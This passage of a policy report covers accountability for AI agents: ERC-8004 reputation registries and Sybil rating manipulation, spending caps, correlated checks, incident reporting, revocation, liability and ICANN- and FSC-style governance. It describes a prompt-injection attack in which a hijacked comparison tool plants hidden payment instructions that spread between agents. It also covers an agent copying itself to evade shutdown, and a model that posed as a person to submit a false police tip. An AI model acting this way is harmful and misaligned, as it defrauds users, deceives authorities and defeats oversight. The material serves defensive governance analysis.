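An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. A forfeitable deposit avoids charging honest people, but everyone must accept some authority to decide when somebody has cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for her in each setting, such as hotel booking. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Using such an identifier is optional,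 but other people will be wary of anyone who doesn't.

This removes one weakness of the pseudonyms a trusted issuer could give Ana's agent, because the intermediary never holds a list that connects them to her name. It might still guess the connection if a new pseudonym appears right after she asks for one. But there is also no sealed name for a court to open, so a hotel could use the identifier to shut out a guest who had cheated it, but not to find her and sue. For agents, the limit would also have to apply to the person or company behind them, since one owner can run dozens of agents, as many did on Moltbook.

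### What ERC-8004 promised

ERC-8004 is a large, recent test of public reputation for agents. It runs on blockchains, shared records that many computers maintain, to which anyone can add entries for a small fee and from which nobody can delete them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and choose one another "without pre-existing trust". It has three parts:

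- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number that links to a file describing its services.
- The Reputation Registry collects ratings.
- The Validation Registry records independent checks, such as technical proofs or a rerun of the job by someone who has put down a deposit.

De Rossi and colleagues wanted security to be "proportional to value at risk". A customer ordering a pizza might rely on ratings, while someone seeking a medical diagnosis could demand stronger checks.

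A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to sign a permission before a customer could rate it, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 dropped both requirements. An agent's registered owner and operators can't rate it, but anyone else can submit almost any number under any label. The draft had warned that fake identities could inflate ratings even with signed permissions, and left outside services to work out which raters to trust.

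### What the registries contain

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on three blockchains, from their launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files the entries link to and examined fees and payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
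| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. This is the study's closest estimate of the share in real use, but it is rough. A listed service may not work or have any customers. But the test requires one exact format label, so it may also miss some working agents, especially on Base, where a quarter of the agents had files that failed it. On Ethereum, 53% of agents linked to no file. Some of the bulk registration has an innocent explanation. For example, an account associated with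 a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

The ratings are difficult to compare. Some people used a label such as "review" for scores out of 5, while others used the same label for scores out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base record an agent's revenue in dollars. Many ratings do not concern honesty. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 980 early ratings from 197 addresses, and common labels included whether an agent was running and could be reached.

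The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme entry can overwhelm it. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero. Capping scores at 100 would rule out this attack, but not a slower one. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t*, an attacker needs the following number of perfect ratings, rounded up:

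*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to raise the average to 90. Among labels that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more.

One rating costs about 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. The payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to individual agents on Base had a median of 70 cents per agent, 259 times the cost of a rating there. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but little money was passing through these agents. The study does not establish whether manipulated scores caused anyone a loss.

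The researchers looked for Sybil attacks by tracing the first money each rater's wallet had received and flagging raters whose funds led back to a common source. A common source suggests an attack but doesn't prove one, because the same source can fund wallets for several independent people. The largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which strengthens the case.

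The purpose of these ratings is less clear. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as expected from self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Xiong and colleagues think the pattern looks more like automated seeding than independent reviews.

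The most serious gap between the original promise and what was built is the missing third part, the Validation Registry. Xiong and colleagues found none confirmed on the main networks during the study. Security therefore could not rise with the value at risk, because someone seeking a medical diagnosis had only the same ratings as someone ordering a pizza. The promise of public records was kept more fully. Outsiders could trace the raters' funding only because every entry was open to inspection, which is seldom true of ratings on a commercial platform.

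Xiong and colleagues propose a fixed scale for each label, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on each rater's influence. (One rater on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.) They also propose requiring evidence of a real transaction, making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, and treating wallets with a common source of funds as one rater. They have not tested these changes. Requiring proof of payment would stop people from rating agents they had never paid, but a fraudster could still pay his own agent from a second wallet, get a genuine receipt, and recover the money, less fees. Grouping wallets by their funding would catch him only if the second wallet's money could be traced to the same source as his other wallet's.

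## Limits, monitoring, withdrawal and compensation

Certificates, ratings and proofs will sometimes let a dishonest or faulty agent through. The harm it then does depends on the limits on its authority, how soon someone notices, how fast others stop accepting it, and whether anyone compensates its victims.

### Starting with small sums

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority. An agent that has earned little trust gets a low cap on each transaction, and a person has to oversee its work. An agent with a good reputation gets higher caps and less supervision. With invented numbers, Ana's personal agent could treat an unfamiliar search agent like this:

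| Stage | How the search agent reaches it | What it may do alone | What Ana must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Valid credentials | Search for hotels and suggest them | Every booking |
| Limited | 50 bookings without a complaint | Book rooms and pay up to 150 euros in advance | Larger advance payments |
| Established | 500 bookings, and a 500-euro deposit from its company | Pay up to 600 euros in advance | Anything over the trip's budget |

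The offer of a room for 500 euros in advance would go to Ana, who might decide that saving 20 euros isn't worth the risk.

The deposit in the last row matters more than the 500 bookings. In the earlier example, the search company would lose only 198 euros of future business by cheating, which is enough to protect a payment of 150 euros but not one of 600. With the deposit also at stake, it would lose 698 euros.

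A cap for each customer doesn't limit the total the company can take. If it kept 150 euros from each of two customers on the same evening, it would gain 300 and lose the same 198. Ana's agent can't prevent this because it has information only about Ana. A booking platform could prevent it by limiting the total advance payments a company holds at any one time.

The right limit also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For sensitive work, such as handling health records, an agent would get permission only when needed and only for that task.

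### Checks that fail together

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of bad agents. A bad agent gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now add a 5% chance that the checks share a fault that defeats all of them. The combined miss rate becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

A fourth check of the same quality, open to the same fault, would only reduce this to 5.0%, while halving the chance of a shared fault would reduce it to 2.6%. The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. If the fault lies in the checks themselves, almost no bad agents get through on most days, but all of them get through on days when the fault occurs.

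The most likely shared faults are easy to name:

- **The same model.** If one language model powers the certification test, the live monitor and the panel that settles disputes, a text that fools one may fool all three.
- **The same issuer.** If one company signs both the identity credential and the test certificate, a thief who steals its signing key can forge both.
- **The same cloud provider.** One outage could take down the monitor, the logs and the list of revoked credentials together.

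A relying party will struggle to estimate its own version of the 5% because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can verify how many agents in an open environment depend on the same model.

More checks also stop more honest agents. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 2% of them, together they reject about 5.9%.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Suppose a thief takes over a hotel-comparison tool that many travel companies' agents consult. The tool still returns correct prices, but adds a hidden instruction to send advance payments to a new account. Ana has approved the 500-euro offer, the search agent follows the instruction, and the thief gets her money. Reid and colleagues describe a similar attack in which agents repeat the hidden instruction in their summaries to other agents. Within hours, the instruction is active in dozens of organisations that have never dealt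 with one another.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how AI providers monitor for problems. Filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews search stored logs for patterns. These tools miss many incidents. In one study the paper cites, of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A payment of the right amount for the right trip may pass every filter, so Ana may be the first to notice a problem, when she arrives and the hotel has no booking for her.

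Sometimes the victim has no way to notice what an agent has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an exercise in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. It sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model posed as a person who might have information, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

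The tip ended up marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. If a detective had believed it, 81 days would have been long enough to question the wrong people and neglect better leads. The police would also have struggled to discover that the tip came from a model, because it appeared to come from a person and the evidence was in Anthropic's records. Until Anthropic found the problem, nobody could warn the owners of other sites in the exercise to check what they had received.

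### Finding out who did it

When Ana complains, someone has to trace the payment. The hotel's log shows nothing, but her agent's log shows that she approved a booking, the search company's log shows a payment order, and the tool operator's log shows the answer that contained the hidden instruction.

These logs may not combine into a complete record of the trip. Each company may use its own reference number for the trip and delete its records on a different date. Each also has reasons to keep its log private, because the log contains other customers' data and, as Tomašev and colleagues note, a company may not want its clients to know which suppliers it uses.

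Reid and colleagues propose that the companies agree in advance on a system in which every agent's identifier leads to a responsible principal and all the companies use a shared log that no participant can alter unnoticed. Each company would also sign the record of its own agents' actions, which commits it to one version of events.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a lighter arrangement for long delegation chains. Each agent checks the work of the agent it hired and passes a signed report back up the chain. Ana's agent then needs to trust only the search agent's checking. This would have failed in Ana's case, because the comparison tool had fooled the search agent, which would have signed an honest but mistaken report.

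### Making a withdrawal take effect

The search company can revoke its agent's credential within seconds, but a hotel that hasn't heard about the revocation will keep accepting it. Reid and colleagues say there is no reliable way to broadcast a revocation unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check the credential. Decentralised systems usually deal with this by issuing credentials that expire quickly, which the agent must keep renewing. This works less well for agents that run for months.

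An agent can also miss a change in its own authority. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

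The most an agent can misspend before a revocation takes effect is its maximum spending rate multiplied by the delay, so a low spending limit makes slow revocation less dangerous. An agent that can pay for 20 rooms an hour at 150 euros each can misspend 72,000 euros if revocation takes a day. A credential that expires after an hour reduces the maximum to 3,000 euros, and also limiting the agent to two rooms an hour reduces it to 300 euros.

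Tomašev and colleagues would make some revocations automatic. If an agent's reputation score fell suddenly, or software flagged suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on. This is much faster than waiting for a person to act, but a rival could trigger the breaker with a burst of false complaints. A short freeze followed by human review would harm an honest company less than outright revocation.

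An agent can keep running after its credential is revoked, and it can still use any service that doesn't check credentials. Reid and colleagues also consider an extreme case, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. They suggest limits on spending, computing resources and the number of copies. These limits have to be in place before the agent starts.

### Telling others

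Other travel companies need to know the name of the compromised tool, the thief's account number and the time of the first diverted payment. None of this identifies Ana. The search company might still prefer to say nothing, since a warning would reveal its own failure. Reid and colleagues would therefore require every participant in a shared system to report incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues find that AI incident reports have no common basis. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. AI companies have no standard way to rank incidents by urgency and no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Other high-risk industries use such systems to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Proposed reporting forms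 collect different facts, and few explain how to describe an incident that involves several interacting systems. Nor is it settled whether a fault that recurs in a thousand deployments counts as one incident or a thousand.

An incident's legal definition determines whether and how soon a company must report it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A false tip that went to spam would probably not meet either law's definition.

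A company probably wouldn't have to report the theft of 500 euros. If a thief took that much from each of 10,000 travellers through forty companies, each company might see only a few hundred small losses and report none of them. For this reason, some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that this would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. They offer their monitoring guidelines and report template as a starting point.

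### Undoing the damage

Repair is easiest when a payment doesn't become final at once. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, during which a principal can still cancel. If payments to a new account had to wait a day, Ana's bank could have stopped this one. A card issuer can sometimes reverse a payment later.

Some harm can't be reversed. If the thief had taken a scan of Ana's passport, nobody could make him forget it, and the best protection would have been not to give the search agent the scan. A full refund may also come too late, because Ana needs a room on the night she arrives and the 500 euros would not come back until next month.

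### Watching the network without reading everyone's messages

Only the combined records of all forty companies would show that one tool had stolen from their customers. A central body that read every agent's messages would see the pattern, but it would also learn the travel plans, illnesses and finances of millions of people. Sidhu and colleagues list the division of monitoring duties as an unsolved problem.

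Some patterns are visible in information that is already open. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace where sellers' agents watch one another's prices and gradually learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war. Prices settle well above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. An inspector would find no sign of this in the agents' messages to one another, but the marketplace operator could detect the matching price rises and suspend the agents.

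In other cases the monitor needs only a total, and companies can calculate one without revealing their own figures. Suppose three hotels want to know how many rooms the search company released late. Their private figures are 12, 30 and 9. Each hotel splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part for hotel A | Part for hotel B | Part for hotel C | Private figure |
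|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hotel A | 5 | 20 | −13 | 12 |
| From hotel B | −8 | 11 | 27 | 30 |
| From hotel C | 14 | −6 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum that each hotel publishes | 11 | 25 | 15 | 51 in total |

The published sums add up to 51, the true total, and no hotel has seen another's figure. Real systems draw the parts from a huge range of numbers, so a single part reveals nothing about a figure. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest using to monitor work that involves private data. The method doesn't stop a hotel from entering a false figure, and two hotels that pool their information can work out the third's.

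A body that received only such totals could watch for trouble without holding anyone's messages. Hotels, search companies and consumer groups could agree on which totals it collects and what level triggers an alarm. If late releases passed that level, a regulator or court could demand the records of the company concerned. Separating the alarm from the power to open records would protect most travellers from scrutiny, though not perfectly. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in aggregated data. Reid and colleagues say that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents in open environments does not yet exist.

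### Who should pay for Ana's room

If the thief has spent the 500 euros, Ana, the search company, the developer of its language model or the operator of the comparison tool could bear the loss.

Ana chose to use an agent and approved the payment, but she saw only an ordinary hotel booking and couldn't have found the hidden instruction. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is included mainly to take the blame. Even Ana's agreement to the terms of sale may be doubtful. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *Agentic AI Part II*, considers it unsettled whether a consumer has given informed consent when her agent dealt with a site's terms for her. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises the same doubt about small businesses, which may have no more technical knowledge than Ana.

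The search company is a better candidate, because it chose the tool and could have blocked payments to unknown accounts. *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, from TidBITS, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is bound by contracts that its human representatives sign, so it should not escape liability by blaming faulty AI. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

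The search company can then try to recover the money from the tool's operator. Tomašev and colleagues think liability should pass along the chain of contracts in this way, so that Ana never has to pursue a company she has never heard of. They would add "liability firebreaks" at set points in a long chain, where an agent's side must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the principal for new authority. Passing liability along the chain works badly if the comparison tool is free and maintained by a volunteer, with no contract and no money to pay a claim. It also does little for an OpenClaw user, who is her own deployer.

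The model's developer also played a part, because its model followed an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* recommends that liability law hold developers responsible for technology they profit from. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies accountable for what their systems do.

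Suing a developer or deployer for negligence can be difficult. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that opaque models with unpredictable failures make it hard to establish that a company could have foreseen the harm, or that its conduct caused it. On foreseeability, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, and need not ask about the exact sequence of events. They argue that a deployer ought to expect agents to exceed their instructions, since agents have already done so in published incidents. California sued a developer, OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

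Legal scholars disagree about how much has to change. Maarten Herbosch, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the law of civil wrongs needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law graduate, sees a deeper problem, because debates about liability assume that one developer supplies one deployer, who serves one user. Ana's payment passed through several companies' systems. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceable records before courts have to improvise. Both may be right, since existing law could settle most of Ana's claim if she could prove what happened, but at present she probably couldn't. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* agreed that people's ability to tell who is acting, and for whom, "remains deeply limited".

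### Registration, bonds and insurance

Winning a claim against a company is little use if the company has vanished or has no money. Blycha and colleagues propose that every agent be registered to an identified person or company, and that organisations admit only registered agents. The requirements could rise with the agent's authority. An agent that only reads public pages might need no registration, one that makes small payments would need a named responsible party, and one that handles large sums would also need a bond or insurance.

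A bond is money that a company sets aside to pay claims. A bond of 50,000 euros would fully repay 100 customers who had each lost 500 euros. If 1,000 customers had each lost 500 euros, the same bond would pay each of them 50 euros.

Insurance can cover larger losses by pooling many companies' risks, provided that the losses don't all come at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for 500,000 euros. The insurer expects ten claims a year, and if they are independent it will almost never see more than twenty. But if all the clients use the same model and one flaw would cause every claim, it will see 1,000 claims about one year in a hundred and none in the other years. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to 500 million euros. It would have good reason to ask which model each client uses, and to charge more or refuse cover when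 too many use the same one.

These requirements favour large firms. If tying up money costs 8% a year, a bond of 500,000 euros costs 40,000 euros a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in 400,000 euros a year, and 0.01% for one that takes in 400 million. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, makes the related objection that American states' liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that a moratorium would replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

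Dropping the requirements would help small firms at their customers' expense. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that liability gives companies a financial reason to find dangers before release. That reason is weak for a company with no assets to lose. Blycha and colleagues warn that making deployers pay regardless of fault, without any practical way to manage or insure the risk, could deter people from using agents at all. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) weighs several approaches to harm from autonomous AI and calls for research into combining them.

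Basing the bond on the customers' money a company holds at any one time could ease the burden. A new search company with 100 open bookings and a cap of 150 euros on each holds at most 15,000 euros. A bond of that size would cost it 1,200 euros a year and grow with its business. Regulators would have to add up the bookings of companies with the same owner, or a large firm could split itself into many small ones.

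Cost also affects which users are protected. Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety could become a "luxury good" and that poorer people could be left with cheap agents that skip the checks. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for financial transactions and health data.

Marek gave up his trip because of the extra holds. A bond or insurance policy that pays only people who can prove a loss and name the company responsible would pay him nothing. Charging the company for every room it releases late would not compensate him either, but it would make the company less likely to hold four rooms for one traveller.

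## How Internet and forestry bodies share decisions

Someone has to decide how much to charge search companies for releasing rooms late, and what counts as late. Hotels would probably want a high charge and search companies a low one. Travellers with agents might prefer no charge, and Marek doesn't know about the issue. They may all be in different countries, so no single government can settle the matter. The bodies that coordinate the Internet and an organisation that certifies forests have faced disputes like this for decades.

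### Four bodies with narrow tasks

An address such as example.org works only if the name leads everyone to the same place, the computer there has a number that no other computer is using, and the machines exchange data in a common format. Different organisations handle each of these. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the names. Each Regional Internet Registry distributes the numbers in its own part of the world. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards, and has now begun to work on agents too.

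Governments, companies and campaigners meet every year at the Internet Governance Forum, under United Nations sponsorship, to talk about Internet policy. The forum can't bind anyone, and its discussions stop short of "solutions", as CircleID (2014) put it.

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) points out that none of these organisations runs the Internet. He thinks they are effective partly because each has a limited role in a system that spreads technical responsibility widely.

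ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit the organization to its mission of keeping the Internet's names and numbers stable and secure. It may not go beyond that mission to regulate the services that use a name or what they publish, and it may not compete with the companies that run or sell names. It has no regulatory authority from any government, so it works by signing and enforcing contracts with those companies.

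A registry of agents could follow the same pattern. It would record which company is responsible for the search agent but have no say over whether that agent may hold four rooms. Companies would have less to fear from joining and less reason to fight over who controls the registry. Some other body would then have to decide whether the agent may hold the rooms, and ICANN is a poor guide to that because its rules keep it away from such questions.

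### Who sits on ICANN's board

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors.

| Who nominates them | Seats |
|---|---|
| A nominating committee, with delegates from ICANN's various groups and the IETF | 8 |
| The organisation for Internet addresses | 2 |
| The organisation for country names, such as .fr | 2 |
| The organisation for generic names, such as .com | 2 |
| Individual Internet users | 1 |
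| Nobody: ICANN's president sits automatically | 1 |

The organisation for generic names is itself a coalition that includes the companies that run the names, the companies that sell them, commercial users (including trademark owners and Internet providers) and non-commercial users. It sends seven voting delegates to the nominating committee, and the committee for individual users sends five. Users therefore have one seat of their own and substantial influence over who fills eight others.

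Apart from the president, no more than five directors may come from any one region of the world. Directors must act in ICANN's interests and not as representatives of whoever nominated them.

The board also decides which groups within the generic-names organisation to recognise, based on how well each one represents the people it claims to speak for and how openly it works. Some test of this kind is necessary, or one company could set up a dozen front groups. But applying the test gives the board some influence over who supervises it.

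No government official may be a director. Instead, any national government can join an advisory committee, and the board must give reasons when it goes against the committee's advice. Advice counts as consensus advice if no member government formally objects to it, and the board can reject consensus advice only with at least 60% of its votes. The board and the committee must then look for a compromise.

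On a board of sixteen, 60% means ten votes. A policy that substantially affects the Internet or outside parties already needs nine, so consensus advice adds only one vote to the requirement. A single government can remove even that advantage by objecting. ICANN guarantees governments a hearing, but they have to rely on their own laws for anything stronger.

### What the community gained in 2016

ICANN began in 1998 by taking over technical work that others had done under contract to the American government, and it long depended on that government. Stuart Lynn, then its president, wrote in the *President's Report* of February 2002 that all of ICANN's achievements had relied in some way on government support. Companies signed agreements with ICANN because the government had made clear that changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level names such as .com, had to go through ICANN.

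American stewardship ended in 2016. New bylaws took effect on 1 October, and they gave the job of restraining the board to an association of five bodies, the Empowered Community. Its members are the organisations for addresses, country names and generic names, the users' committee and the governments' committee. It has no staff or property, and its representatives vote only as their own bodies instruct them. The NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, a page from the regional registries' joint organisation, lists nine powers. The most important allow the community to:

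- appoint and remove directors, or recall the entire board except the president;
- reject ICANN's budgets and its operating and strategic plans;
- reject ordinary changes to the bylaws;
- approve or refuse changes to the fundamental bylaws.

It can also take ICANN to court to enforce these powers. According to the trade news site Domain Incite, a decision needs at least three of the five bodies in favour and no more than one against, so that one body can't block the rest. The bylaws set a higher threshold for some decisions. Each body counts equally, so the users' committee has as much say as the whole generic-names organisation. The governments' committee can't take part in deciding whether to overturn a board action based on its own consensus advice.

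These powers have already made the board back down once. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*, reported that the board was about to drop an amendment that would have let ICANN switch off its accountability procedures in some circumstances, because the amendment needed the community's approval and clearly wasn't going to get it. The likely replacement would limit accountability only for ICANN's $220 million grant programme.

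A challenge to an ICANN board decision failed in 2026. On 3 May the board approved an amendment that paused ICANN's duty to hold certain reviews of its own work. The users' committee voted 10 to 2 to oppose it, according to ICANN's *ALAC filing a Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), and filed a petition on 1 June. None of the other four bodies joined by the 9 June deadline, so the petition lapsed, as the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records. The others may have agreed with the board. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* describes the pause as temporary, while a group from across the community discusses how to reform the reviews.

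The 2024 amendment would have failed if the community had not acted, but inaction allowed the 2026 amendment to pass.

### The election of 2000

ICANN once let users elect directors. It created the elected seats partly in response to critics who said it favoured large businesses and was not democratic enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stirring the 'Dot-Whatever' Pot*. Applicants had to give a name, an email address and a postal address. ICANN then sent a password by email and a PIN by post, and anyone who entered both became a voting member. It had planned for 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people applied (ICANN, 2000).

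| Region | Applied (preliminary count) | Became members | Voted | Turnout among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% |

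Each region elected one director, and voters ranked the candidates. In Europe and North America, candidates nominated by ordinary members beat those chosen by ICANN's nominating committee. Observers from the Carter Center (2000), an American organisation that monitors elections, called the vote "reasonably free, open, and competitive" and found no sign of deliberate manipulation.

They also found serious problems. ICANN's server couldn't cope with the demand, and perhaps thousands of people failed to register. Some people had trouble getting their PINs where the post was slow or unreliable. Campaigning and media coverage were much more intense in some countries than in others, and the observers believed this had affected the regional results.

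The 44.5% turnout leaves out applicants who gave up before becoming members. Only about 21% of all applicants voted. That was roughly one in 15,000 of the world's Internet users, based on the legal site Mondaq's 2002 figure of 500 million. Because of the regional seats, a vote in Africa counted more than 130 times as much as one in Asia, but Africa's 130 voters would have had almost no influence without a seat of their own.

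### Why ICANN gave up on elections

ICANN asked its At-Large Study Committee, led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, to study what should come next. Its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) concluded that voting by email address was "obviously open to national capture". The committee found no purely online method that gave even moderate confidence of preventing fraud, and it judged that adding checks by post would be complicated and might ruin ICANN's finances.

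Bildt's committee proposed letting individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee elect six of the nineteen directors. Most of them had already paid a company for the name, which made them easier to verify. Hans Klein, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected at a public meeting that this would change the board's planned balance from nine seats each to six against twelve, giving industry and expert representatives the majority. The Berkman Center's *ICANN At Large Study Committee* (2001) contains notes of his remarks. The plan would also have excluded everyone who used the Internet without owning a domain name.

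Lynn opposed public elections. He argued in his 2002 report that the world had no global electorate and no consistent way to verify people's identities. He proposed that governments help choose the board instead, because he thought they had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand self-selected people. A reform committee rejected government seats that May, as Mondaq reported, but the board had already turned away from elections. The board expressed concern about an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters" in its March resolution, in ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002).

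The replacement, known as At-Large, works through local groups that belong to five regional organisations. Each organisation picks two members of a fifteen-member committee, and the nominating committee picks the other five. ICANN's *At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC)* lists 274 groups and 270 individual members in 115 countries and regions. When the board adopted the idea of an advisory committee in 2002, one critic, Jamie Love, wrote that users would become "a volunteer focus group" for ICANN's staff, according to Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*.

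That description is too harsh for today's committee, which nominates a director and has an equal vote in the Empowered Community. But ordinary users who dislike its decisions cannot vote directly to remove anyone, and few are likely to know that it represents them.

A body that wanted millions of agent users to elect its members would run into the same problems. It could deal with some of the fraud better than ICANN could in 2000 by using the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed, which would let each person register only once, without revealing a name. This wouldn't prevent national capture, because a well-organised campaign in one country can turn out thousands of real people. Choosing users by lot, as courts choose jurors, would stop them from selecting themselves, but the body would need a list to draw from. The companies that supply agents have lists of their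 customers, but those lists don't include Marek.

People could also let their agents vote for them, which might greatly increase turnout. But copies of one model might all vote the same way, just as they all chose the same road in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, so the model's developer might end up deciding the election.

### Three chambers with equal votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies that timber comes from responsibly managed forests. Its members join an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. FSC explains that each chamber's votes are split equally between members from the global North and South. It has more than 1,000 members, both individuals and organisations, according to FSC's *Governance*. Each chamber elects four of the twelve directors, according to FSC's *Global Governance & Staff*.

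Each of the six half-chambers therefore has a sixth of the total vote, however many members it has. If timber companies enrolled 900 new members in the northern half of the economic chamber, that half would still have a sixth. Mass enrolment is much less useful here than in an election like ICANN's, though it could still help one faction take over its own chamber.

A body for agents might have one chamber for companies that deploy them, another for the services they visit, and another for the public, including people without agents. Drawing the boundaries would be difficult because a company could claim a place in two chambers, as Amazon could by running a shop and developing shopping agents. Klein had a similar worry about the plan for ICANN in 2001, because its categories of developers and suppliers often overlapped.

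Equal votes have not ended complaints that industry dominates the FSC. In theory, a motion passes only if all three chambers agree. *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, by Earthsight, which campaigns on environmental crime, accuses the timber industry of organising to veto the most important changes at the 2022 assembly in Bali. It also condemns the assembly's decision to reverse the FSC's policy on companies that convert forests into plantations.

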